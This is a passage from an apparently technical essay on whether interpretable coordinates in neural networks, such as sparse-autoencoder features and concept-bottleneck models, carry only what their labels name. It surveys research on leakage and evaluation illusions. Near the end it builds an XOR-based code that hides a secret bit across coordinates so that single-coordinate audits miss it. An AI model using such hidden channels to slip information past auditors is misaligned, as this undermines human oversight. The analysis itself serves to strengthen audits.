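Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. Second, the four sources occupy different regions of the space, so different neighbours rank highest in each. Third, people see patterns that may not be there, and some annotators reported nearly three times as many patterns per direction as others.

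Some meanings held up. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent along a coordinate. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four sources, though that is still far more than chance would produce across all four. The researchers recommend testing labels on several datasets, which catches many wrong labels, but a coordinate could still have another meaning in a fifth dataset.

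A researcher can also test a label by changing the coordinate and observing how the output changes. This shows whether the network uses the coordinate, but the result again depends on where in the text the researcher measures the effect. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, switched off single entries in sparse autoencoders, the smaller networks that rewrite a representation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. An entry is typically active at many places in a text, and researchers usually measure its effect where it is most active. In Noël's experiments, the choice of place accounted for 67% of the variation in the measured effect, more than the choices of entry and autoencoder combined.

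Researchers also disagree about what counts as an illusion. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that methods that intervene on directions in a network can also produce illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the Makelov team's definition of an illusion would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the method.

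### Readable labels for random coordinates

Language models now write most labels for sparse autoencoder entries, and researchers score each label by how well it predicts which other texts will activate the entry. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that this scoring method makes it hard to separate the quality of the label from the interpretability of the entry.

A description can also score high and still make many errors on ordinary text, because the test usually contains as many activating texts as non-activating ones. Suppose a description is right 90% of the time on both kinds, and the entry is active on one text in a thousand. Among a thousand ordinary texts, the description would pick out about 100 wrongly and about one correctly. A person who inferred from the description that the entry was active would nearly always be wrong.

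*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such scores depend on what an autoencoder learns. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each entry is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each entry stands for. The researchers set one of these parts to random values and either froze it or restricted how far training could move it. In their main comparison, each decoder direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The autoencoders had 73,728 entries and took their input from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google.

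| Measure | What it tests | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How closely the reconstruction matches the original representation | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description predicts which texts activate an entry | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single entry can identify a concept, such as the language of a text | 0.72 | 0.66 |
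| Causal editing | Whether swapping entries changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training could still change the restricted directions substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a perpendicular direction that is useful for the training objective, so some of the good scores could come from learning. The completely frozen versions avoid this problem. With a frozen decoder, the probing score was 0.69. With a frozen encoder, a random projection determined which texts activated each entry most, yet roughly 30% of entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5.

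*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes an experiment that randomised the language model instead. In many settings, autoencoders had similar interpretability scores whether the model's weights were random or trained. A random model still passes along information about which words it received, so an entry may respond reliably to a particular word. A label naming that word could be accurate without describing anything the model had learned.

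These results do not show that sparse autoencoders find nothing. The original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that they "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", but the later version presents the findings as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of autoencoders themselves. The paper's statistical tests support this weaker conclusion. Fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

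The causal editing test also had little power in some settings. In a later layer of Gemma and in a second model, both trained and random versions scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The score averages success at changing one fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of autoencoder benchmarks and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that directions can score well after barely moving from their random starting points, but also report that recovered features help detect concepts and change behaviour in particular settings.

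Readable labels are therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the network's own features. Another reason for doubt is that different training runs find different features. Noël cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data share only about 30% of their features if they start from different random values. Each run can produce a list of plausible labels, and the lists will mostly differ. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) treats this inconsistency as a question of identifiability, or whether the data contain enough information to determine the true features.

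### Why data alone cannot choose the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied systems that try to recover the separate factors behind a set of data, such as the colour and shape of an object, without being told what the factors are. They proved that this is impossible unless the learner makes further assumptions.

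The photograph network gives a simple case. Suppose the brightnesses of the left and right halves, L and R, vary independently around an average of zero and follow the same bell curve. Define two new factors:

A = (L + R)/√2

B = (L − R)/√2

A and B also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. They can describe every photograph that L and R can, and each photograph is as likely under one pair as under the other. A learner that sees only photographs therefore cannot tell which pair is the true one.

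The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution. Infinitely many functions f turn the factors z into new factors f(z) that have the same distribution but each depend on all the old ones. One way is to stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the axes, and then undo the stretching. Both sets of factors produce the same data, so a method that recovers one set correctly must completely mix up the other.

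Extra assumptions can single out one set of factors among those that fit the data equally well. If the factors are independent, do not follow bell curves, and combine only through weighted sums, a classical result shows that the data identify them. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that few features are active at once. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When all features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while three others recovered almost none despite explaining about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, the best type recovered 43% and the rest 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. So even a roughly correct assumption can leave most of the rare features unidentified.

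Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven image datasets. Random starting values and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without access to the true factors.

### What labelled examples repair

Concept bottlenecks avoid the tie by using labels during training. For example, the left half of a photograph might be 3 units brighter than average and the right half 1 unit brighter. If an annotator records the left brightness as 3, a coordinate that holds A will not match the label, because its value is 2.83. With enough varied examples, the labels rule out any rotation that mixes the two brightnesses.

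A coordinate that matches human labels on the available examples may be detecting something else that also matches them. Suppose 95% of the patients scanned on one x-ray machine have bone spurs, and 95% of those scanned on another do not. A coordinate that detects only the machine would match the annotators' labels for bone spurs 95% of the time. Testing on more x-rays from the same two machines would give the same result. At a clinic with just one of the machines, the coordinate would give every patient the same value, with or without bone spurs.

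Labels also depend on the people who supplied them, and they cover only concepts that someone thought to list. Even a coordinate that matches its label perfectly may carry other information, which is the subject of the third premise.

### When a machine's concept matches a person's

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, try to define a correct match. They treat interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a particular person, whom they model mathematically as a separate observer of the same world. The machine's concepts are aligned with the person's if the person's names for concepts can be transferred to the machine's coordinates.

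Part of their account is disentanglement, which means that each coordinate responds to at most one underlying factor. Their test relies on interventions. Hold one factor fixed, change the others, and measure how far the coordinate moves in the worst case. If D(i, j) is the average of this worst-case movement for coordinate j over the possible values of factor i, then the representation is disentangled when

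maxⱼ minᵢ D(i, j) = 0.

In words, each coordinate has some factor such that, while that factor is fixed, changing anything else does not affect the coordinate. The faulty bone-spur detector would pass this test because it responds only to the machine. Researchers would have to check the coordinate against its label to find the error. If they could change only the machine and keep the patient's knee the same, the coordinate would move even though the bone spurs had not changed.

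Disentanglement is necessary for alignment but does not guarantee it, even when a coordinate depends on the factor its label names. The label must also fit how the coordinate's values change with that factor. For example, a coordinate might depend only on temperature but rise from freezing to lukewarm and then fall from lukewarm to boiling. Someone who labeled it "temperature" would confuse ice with steam.

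The match also depends on the reader. Marconato and colleagues note that the term "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. Two people can also attach different meanings to the same word. A label that is right for the annotators may therefore mislead an auditor, so a designer has to say whose understanding the labels are meant to match.

The test is hard to apply in full because the worst case covers every possible change to the other factors, including ones nobody has listed. Human concepts can also influence one another, so a researcher can't always vary one while leaving the rest alone. For instance, a change in the severity of a disease may change its symptoms. Marconato and colleagues extend their definition to such cases, but the extension requires knowing how the person's concepts are related.

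### Distinctions that may have no human name

All of this assumes that a suitable human concept exists. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might locate such a distinction, switch it on and off, and predict its effects without being able to say what it means.

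The formal argument compares the number of possible properties with the number of possible descriptions. A property of a network's internal state divides the possible states into those that have it and those that don't, so N states allow 2ᴺ properties. A ten-bit state has 1,024 possible values and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. There are fewer than 2⁴⁷⁶ texts of up to 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, so almost all of those properties have no description that short.

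Pierucci and colleagues add that interpretability researchers are poorly placed to notice features they can't name. With many methods, researchers start with a human concept and search for it inside the model. With others, they judge what they find by whether people can label it. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that resolves unexpectedly, a legal exception that changes the meaning of a rule, and a late step that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly describes all four, but the model might be using something more precise.

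The strongest objection to the counting argument is that it doesn't show which distinctions a trained network uses. Most of the properties it counts are arbitrary collections of states that would be useless for any task. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the existence of untranslatable representations an open empirical question, and their examples are hypothetical. They also expect language models' representations to overlap substantially with human concepts, because the models learn mostly from human writing. They accept that a complete description of a real network with finitely many states exists in principle, although it may be too long to use.

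It would also be hard to show that a distinction is untranslatable, since it may just not have been translated yet. People invent concepts when they need them, and a researcher who knew what activated a feature and what it caused would already have much of what they needed to define a new word for it. The argument does not establish that any network contains an untranslatable feature. But the guarantee requires every coordinate to have an accurate label that people can understand, and a list of readable labels can't establish that either, because the nearest familiar word for a feature with no exact human counterpart could still fit most of the examples that anyone checked.

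## Labelled coordinates that carry more than their labels

A coordinate can have a single meaning and a correct label and still carry information that the label leaves out. The third premise requires every coordinate to be exclusive, which rules this out. Developers usually check something else, namely how well a coordinate predicts the concept in its label. A coordinate can pass that check perfectly without being exclusive. In symbols, a high value of I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ) does not imply that

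I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0.

X is the network's input, such as a knee x-ray. Zⱼ is the value of coordinate j when the network processes X. Cⱼ is the true value of the concept in the coordinate's label, such as whether the knee has a bone spur. I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ) is the mutual information between the coordinate and its concept. I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) is the surplus, which is the information the coordinate still gives about the x-ray once we know whether the knee has a bone spur.

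Because the network computes Zⱼ from X alone, the two quantities add up to everything the coordinate reveals about the input:

I(Zⱼ; X) = I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ) + I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ).

Suppose half the patients have bone spurs, and each of two x-ray machines scans half the patients, regardless of who has a spur. For knees with a spur, the coordinate is 0.9 if the x-ray comes from the first machine and 0.8 if it comes from the second. For knees without one, it is 0.2 or 0.1, respectively. Rounding the coordinate to 0 or 1 always correctly identifies whether there is a spur, so the first term on the right is one bit, the most it can be. The second term is also one bit, because the exact value reveals which machine took the x-ray.

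A network normally produces the same number whenever it receives the same input, so the surplus equals H(Zⱼ | Cⱼ), the uncertainty that remains about the coordinate's value once the concept is known. It is zero only if the concept fixes the value exactly. For the surplus to be zero, a coordinate for a yes-or-no concept must take one value whenever the answer is "yes" and one value whenever it is "no". Most concept bottlenecks don't meet this condition because they use soft coordinates, which hold probabilities that vary from image to image, rather than hard coordinates, which hold only 0 or 1.

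The number would still reveal the machine if a designer changed the label to "the network's confidence that there is a bone spur". That label would be correct whatever number the coordinate held, but it would not describe what the number depends on, so a reader who saw 0.8 instead of 0.9 could not tell that the number carried information about the machine.

### How much 52 bytes can hold

KAIA's vector has only 13 axes, but their exact values can leave a lot of room for information beyond the labels. The vector is 416 bits long, which gives each axis 32 bits if they share the space equally. KAIA's listing on Manifund does not give the number format, but 32 bits is the size of a standard single-precision number.

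Suppose a reader can tell 100 levels apart on every axis, such as 100 grades between cold and hot. Picking out one of 100 levels takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so the reader takes in about 86 bits over 13 axes. That leaves at most about 330 of the 416 bits unread, enough for 41 characters of plain text. The usable space may be slightly smaller. For example, a single-precision number has about 2.1 billion possible values between −1 and 1, so an axis limited to that range would hold 31 bits instead of 32.

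Printing every digit of a coordinate would not ensure that it carries only the information its label names. If the temperature coordinate reads 0.8137, for example, temperature may account for only the first two digits. The rest could be rounding noise, or they could depend on something unrelated to temperature.

This count is an upper limit on how much extra information the coordinates can carry, but it isn't evidence that a system uses any of it. Testing that requires an experiment, and researchers have run several on concept bottlenecks.

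### Predicting parity from digits that never appear

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a case in which the true concept values could not help with the prediction task. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained one network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer to both was always no. They trained a second network to predict whether each digit was odd or even from the first network's two outputs. The second network reached 69% accuracy, while the true concept values would have allowed only 50%, because half the digits were odd.

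The first network had learned its concepts without any information about parity, so its training did not favour encoding parity. But its outputs were probabilities that depended on an image's distance from the network's boundary for each concept, and that distance varies between digits. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the output for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most. They could predict parity with 86% accuracy from that direction alone, so even an output that only partly tracked it was useful for predicting parity.

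Earlier in 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues had found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that concept coordinates encode more than their concepts. According to Mahinpei and colleagues, Margeloiu's team blamed training both stages together and suggested training the concept stage without reference to the final task. The parity experiment used this approach and still produced leakage.

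Another experiment used concepts with no meaning. The researchers drew random planes through the space of possible pixel values for images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. Each concept was which side of one plane an image fell on. They then compared how well a network could predict whether a digit was odd or even from these yes-or-no values and from a concept network's probabilities, averaging over ten runs.

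| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received all the pixels reached 99%, so the 100 meaningless concepts preserved much of the information needed for the task. The gap between the two columns shows how much the probabilities added. The yes-or-no values also did much better than chance, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that even hard concepts like these can encode more than designers intend. This doesn't violate the third premise, because each value can help without carrying anything beyond its own label. The side of a random plane that an image falls on has some statistical connection with parity, and many such facts together narrow down the digit.

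### Why a probability reveals more than a concept

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the effect with points on a plane. In one dataset, the points form four clouds at different heights, and only the upper two have the concept. The model has to predict a target that alternates from cloud to cloud, so knowing the concept does not help predict it.

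Suppose the concept network scores each point by its height h and turns the score into a probability with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). The centres of the clouds then have these values:

| Height | Concept | Probability of the concept | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.73 | 0 |
| −1 | No | 0.27 | 1 |
| −2 | No | 0.12 | 0 |

Rounding each probability gives the right concept in every row but leaves the target at even odds. The exact probability determines both.

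Lockhart and colleagues predicted the target for a new point from the three training points with the most similar concept values. The predictions were 85.6% accurate with soft concepts and 49.5% accurate with hard ones. In their version of the digit experiment, also with two digits missing, accuracy was 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones.

On another of their datasets, soft concepts reached 99.5% and hard ones 48.6%, but leakage may not explain the whole gap. The researchers had moved two of the clouds, one with the concept and one without it, so that they overlapped slightly. Both clouds belonged to the same target class, so uncertainty about the concept was real evidence about the target.

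They tried to separate this uncertainty from other information by running the concept network many times with different neurons randomly switched off. They rounded each answer to yes or no and averaged the votes. On the overlapping clouds, the votes raised accuracy from 48.6% to 59.5%, so uncertainty measured this way accounts for about 11 of the gap's 51 percentage points. On the first dataset, where uncertainty should not help, accuracy stayed at 49.7%. The votes may measure uncertainty imperfectly, but most of the gap seems to have come from something else.

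Under the third premise, even legitimate uncertainty counts as surplus information. A bone-spur reading of 0.6 may reveal that the x-ray is blurred, which you couldn't learn from knowing only whether there was a spur. An exclusive coordinate therefore can't express confidence. Some researchers consider this leakage benign, but a guarantee that the coordinate carries nothing but its label has to exclude it.

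### Hard and decorrelated concepts

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe a hard bottleneck as one with binary concepts and two separately trained stages. They regard such models as free of leakage by definition, because the final stage never receives the exact concept probabilities.

Strict exclusivity also requires the hard values to be right every time, because the pattern of mistakes can carry information. A hard model tested in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* predicted 95.15% of concept values correctly on photographs of birds. An average error rate of 4.85% allows at most 0.28 bits of surplus per concept, or about 31 bits over all 112 concepts. Identifying one of the 200 species takes fewer than 8 bits. As with KAIA, this is a limit on capacity and doesn't show that the model uses that capacity. In a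 bottleneck that fits the definition from Parisini and colleagues, the final stage learns only from true concept values, so it cannot learn a code hidden in the errors.

A model can also use binary concepts in a way that carries more information than their rounded values. The main model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* draws many sets of yes-or-no values for each image, makes a prediction from each set and averages the predictions. The paper reports that the model does not suffer from leakage. But a concept with a probability of 0.9 comes up "yes" more often than one with a probability of 0.6, so the average still depends on the probabilities and can differ between two images whose rounded concepts are identical.

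Another proposed remedy, concept whitening, makes the coordinates uncorrelated and aligns some of them with chosen concepts. But correlation measures only linear relationships. If one coordinate takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square, their correlation is zero even though the first determines the second.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whitening on images of the digits 1 to 6. They aligned one dimension of the representation with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left the others free. A separate network could then predict from any single dimension whether the digit was a 1, with over 95% accuracy, and did equally well for 2 and 3. That compares with about 83% for always answering "no", since each digit makes up about a sixth of the images. Each dimension in this model was a grid of numbers, which the standard check of a dimension's label reduces to one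 number. A dimension can therefore pass the check while the rest of the grid carries information about other concepts.

### Why ordinary training produces leakage

Nothing in these experiments rewarded concealment. When both stages of a bottleneck train together, training minimises the sum of the task error and λ times the concept error. Minimising this sum can favour leakage even when every concept prediction is correct.

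Suppose a concept is present and its coordinate is 0.99. Lowering the coordinate to 0.97 for some images raises the concept error by only 0.020, using the standard measure of error, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the final stage can use the difference to raise its probability for the right target from 50% to 60%, the task error falls by 0.182. With λ set to 1, the total error falls, so training pushes the network towards this change, and the coordinate still rounds to the correct value. λ would have to be about 9 before this particular change stopped reducing the total error.

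Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduced leakage to a minimum above zero in each type of model. When λ was higher than about 10, training favoured the concepts so heavily that the models either did worse at the task or leaked more again.

Training the concept stage first removes this incentive, but the network can still give different numbers to different "no" answers, and the second stage learns to use any differences that improve its predictions. How much extra information it receives depends on routine engineering choices. In another toy problem from Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts predicted the target 74.5% of the time. A concept network's outputs predicted it 95.9% of the time, or 89.5% if the network limited them to between 0 and 1. A bottleneck's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its concepts explain the task.

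Leakage tends to be worse when the list of concepts leaves out something the task requires. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments using concepts from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers that. The model can learn to encode whether the cancer has spread in the exact value of the coordinate for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrected that coordinate would delete the information about spread without knowing it was there.

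Mahinpei and colleagues reproduced this situation with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a target that was positive when at least two of them were true. They gave the model coordinates for only two of the concepts, and its accuracy exceeded 90%. Perfect knowledge of those two concepts allows at most 75% accuracy, because they determine the answer when they agree but leave only a 50% chance of guessing it when they differ.

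Each of the two labelled coordinates predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. An added spare coordinate did not reliably capture the missing concept, and the labelled coordinates still predicted that concept with an AUC of almost 0.7. Even when all three concepts had their own labelled coordinates, each coordinate predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of about 0.65.

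A final stage that is too simple can have a similar effect. For example, a weighted sum alone can't compute whether exactly one of two concepts is true, so training may lead the earlier network to store the answer in the concept coordinates. Parisini and colleagues detected more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed necessary concepts, and in 7 of 9 when the final stage was too simple for the task.

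### Measuring leakage

A model's accuracy in identifying concepts doesn't show whether it is leaky. Parisini and colleagues compared two soft models that identified every concept correctly in computer-generated pictures of shapes and differed only in λ. When the researchers replaced all the concept outputs with the true values, the model with λ = 0.1 still predicted the target perfectly. The accuracy of the model with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33%, because its final stage relied on information that the true values didn't contain.

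This test has a blind spot, since a model can leak and still do well when someone corrects its concepts. Parisini and colleagues therefore proposed two scores based on mutual information. The first, concepts-task leakage, compares how much a coordinate reveals about the target Y with how much its true concept would reveal:

CTLⱼ = max(0, [I(Zⱼ; Y) − I(Cⱼ; Y)] / H(Y)).

Suppose the target is positive when either of two concepts is true, and each concept is independently true half the time. The target has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the first concept alone provides 0.31 bits. If the first coordinate reveals the target completely, it provides all 0.81 bits, so its score is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62.

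The second score, interconcept leakage, compares how much two coordinates reveal about each other with how much their true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Zᵢ; Zⱼ)/√(H(Zᵢ)H(Zⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

Some concepts naturally go together, such as a bird's black crown and black throat, so dependence between the coordinates counts as leakage only when it exceeds the dependence between the concepts themselves.

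For hard models, neither score differed significantly from zero on any dataset. Soft models leaked even at the best setting of λ, and the minimum leakage was higher still for models that passed on logits, the unbounded scores that a network normally converts into probabilities. Concepts-task leakage correlated with the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced the model's outputs, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight dataset settings. The older Oracle Impurity Score gave hard models scores comparable to those of models with substantial leakage.

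Scores of zero on both measures would still not establish the third premise, because the measures cover only information about the target and the other coordinates. Suppose one coordinate reveals which x-ray machine took the picture, and the machine is unrelated to arthritis or any other concept. Both scores would be zero, but the coordinate would carry a full bit beyond its label. Leakage can also cancel out in the first score when a coordinate detects its concept poorly, because leaked information can make up for the information about the target that the coordinate loses.

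Researchers can also retrain a model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images. The shuffled labels contain no information about any particular image, so accuracy above chance means information about the image is reaching the output in some other way. The experiment with the missing 4s and 5s uses the same principle, since a label that is always "no" is just as uninformative. But retraining creates a new model, and leakage can improve its accuracy more than it would for a model trained on useful concepts. The test therefore shows what leakage a design allows, and a model trained on the real labels may leak less.

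### Leakage in current architectures

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) compares four architectures on images of fictional robots whose body parts determine their type. The standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) represents each concept with one number, a concept embedding model (CEM) with a list of numbers, and a probabilistic model (ProbCBM) with a probability distribution. An energy-based model (ECBM) trains concept detection and label prediction jointly.

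The researchers measured accuracy before and after replacing the models' uncertain concept predictions with the correct labels. They did this once with the concepts that determined a robot's type and once with concepts a language model had chosen.

| Architecture | Real concepts, before | Real concepts, after | Language model's concepts, before | Language model's concepts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
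| CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.3% | 85.2% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 83.0% | 68.7% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 84.5% | 70.5% |

Corrections helped every architecture when the concepts were the right ones, but they made three of the four much less accurate when the concepts came from the language model. Poor labels could have caused this, so Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the test using each model's own answers, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding left every yes-or-no answer unchanged, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on the exact outputs, which rounding removed. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets.

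The CEM barely changed, but the procedure intervened on only about 5% of the robots because the CEM was uncertain about so few concepts. The small change is therefore not evidence that it leaks less. According to Parisini and colleagues, the CEM's lists of numbers carry extra information about the task by design. They cite an experiment on bird photographs in which removing up to 90% of the labelled concepts left a CEM's accuracy essentially unchanged.

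The robots also show that a model can carry extra information without making much use of it. Skirzyński and colleagues tested a CEM on robots with types of feet that its training data lacked and none of its concepts described. A probe trained on these robots could predict with 99% accuracy, from the CEM's concept representations, whether the feet were pointed or flat. But a probe trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The network encoded the two groups differently, so its final stage, which had learned only from familiar feet, could make little use of the information.

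Low leakage can also mean that a model is bypassing its concepts. Until someone intervenes, the ECBM predicts the robot's type from the same encoding of the image that it uses to detect the concepts, so information about the type doesn't have to pass through the concept outputs. A leakage score computed only from those outputs could be close to zero even if the model based its prediction on information that no label described.

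## Information held jointly by several coordinates

The fourth premise is that the coordinates together carry no information beyond their separate labels. It fails if several coordinates jointly store a fact that no label describes. It also fails if the coordinates store only what their labels describe but the network uses a combination of them that nobody has labelled.

### Distributed representations and coarse coding

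*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways for a network to represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit (a single computing element). In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. KAIA's vector is distributed in this sense, because every word has a value on all 13 axes and no axis stands for a word. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) describes the distributed view as the prevailing one among neuroscientists.

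Superposition produces distributed representations, but a code can also be distributed when every unit has a clear meaning. Suppose a network uses 100 units, each either on or off, to record the position of a dot in a square. A local code could divide the square into a 10-by-10 grid and assign one unit to each cell. A dot moving straight across the square would then produce ten different codes.

Hinton and colleagues showed that large, overlapping zones do better, a method they call coarse coding. Replace the grid with 100 circles scattered at random, each with a radius of one-tenth of the square's side. The moving dot now passes through about 20 circles, and the pattern of active units changes whenever it enters or leaves one. That gives roughly 40 different codes instead of ten. Larger circles make each unit vaguer but the whole code more precise, because the dot crosses more boundaries.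 For n units with zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions, the accuracy a follows

a ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹,

whereas the accuracy of a local code grows only with the kth root of n. Doubling the radius in a six-dimensional space therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate. The method works only when few things are present at once. If several dots fall inside the same circles, the pattern no longer shows where each one is.

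Every unit in this code has a simple, true label, such as "the dot is inside circle 37". The label determines whether the unit is on or off, so the unit is exclusive. No single label gives the dot's precise position, which has to be worked out from which circles contain the dot and which don't. Hinton and colleagues write that "the combination of active units is far more specific" than any one of them.

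### Do the parts have meanings of their own?

In the late 1980s, cognitive scientists disagreed about what the parts of such patterns mean. Smolensky (1988) argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the numbers in a network correspond to features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use. A pattern of many such features would then represent a familiar concept.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that this still gives the parts meanings and only slices them "thinner". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the existence of such features favoured neither side, because researchers who treat thought as the manipulation of symbols had also long broken concepts into features, in fields from phonetics to vision. Their main objection concerned how parts combine. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.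 They explained this by proposing that thoughts are structured like sentences, and concluded that a network could at most implement a system with that structure.

Chalmers answered with experiments in which distributed representations supported operations that depend on structure. Smolensky proposed that patterns of activity could encode the tree-like structures used in symbolic theories, but Fodor (1997) argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution still failed.

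The fourth premise doesn't depend on whether Smolensky or Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about human minds, because on either view someone who reads the parts separately misses something. Smolensky held that the concepts a reader cares about belong to whole patterns. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts and differ only in how those parts fit together.

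### A secret that neither coordinate reveals

In these cases, a reader who knew all the labels and how they fit together could work out the rest. A joint code can also store a fact that no set of correct labels would reveal. Suppose an x-ray network has one coordinate for bone spurs and another for narrowing of the joint space, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. Let s be a secret bit that records which of two machines took the x-ray. Both machines are used equally often, and the choice of machine is unrelated to either condition. Let N be the result of a fair coin toss independent of the x-ray.

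The network adds 0.1 to the first coordinate if N is 1. It adds 0.1 to the second if N XOR s is 1. XOR compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For a patient who has bone spurs but no narrowing, there are four equally likely cases:

| N | s | N XOR s | Bone spurs | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
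| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

A bone-spur reading of 1.1 occurs once with each machine, and so does every other reading in the last two columns. Either coordinate alone therefore gives zero bits about the machine. Together they give one full bit, because the digits after the decimal point match when s is 0 and differ when s is 1. In symbols,

I(Z₁; s) = 0,  I(Z₂; s) = 0,  I(Z₁, Z₂; s) = 1.

Both coordinates also satisfy the third premise. Once a reader knows that the patient has bone spurs, the first coordinate reveals only the result of a coin toss, which adds no information about the x-ray. The second coordinate, read alone, adds none either. An audit that checks one coordinate at a time can therefore pass all of them even though the state contains a hidden variable. The two leakage scores from Parisini and colleagues would also fail to detect the hidden variable, even if it were the model's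 prediction target, because neither score tests what a pair of coordinates reveals about the target.

Checking pairs would expose this code, but the network could spread a secret over more coordinates. With three, it could add an independent coin toss to each of two coordinates and the XOR of both tosses and the secret to the third. Any two of the coordinates would then reveal nothing about the secret. The bird model from Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts, which form 6,216 pairs, 227,920 triples and about 5 × 10³³ combinations of all sizes. An auditor who knew which secret to look for could train a probe on all the coordinates at once, but the probe might not find a complicated code.

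### Why the code needs shared randomness or leakage

This objection has a limit. A joint code of this kind is impossible if every coordinate is exclusive and is also a deterministic function of the input, meaning that the same x-ray always produces the same value. The surplus of a deterministic coordinate is H(Zⱼ | Cⱼ), which is zero only if the concept alone fixes the coordinate's value. There is then some function gⱼ for which Zⱼ = gⱼ(Cⱼ), and the whole state is

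Z = (g₁(C₁), g₂(C₂), …, gₖ(Cₖ)).

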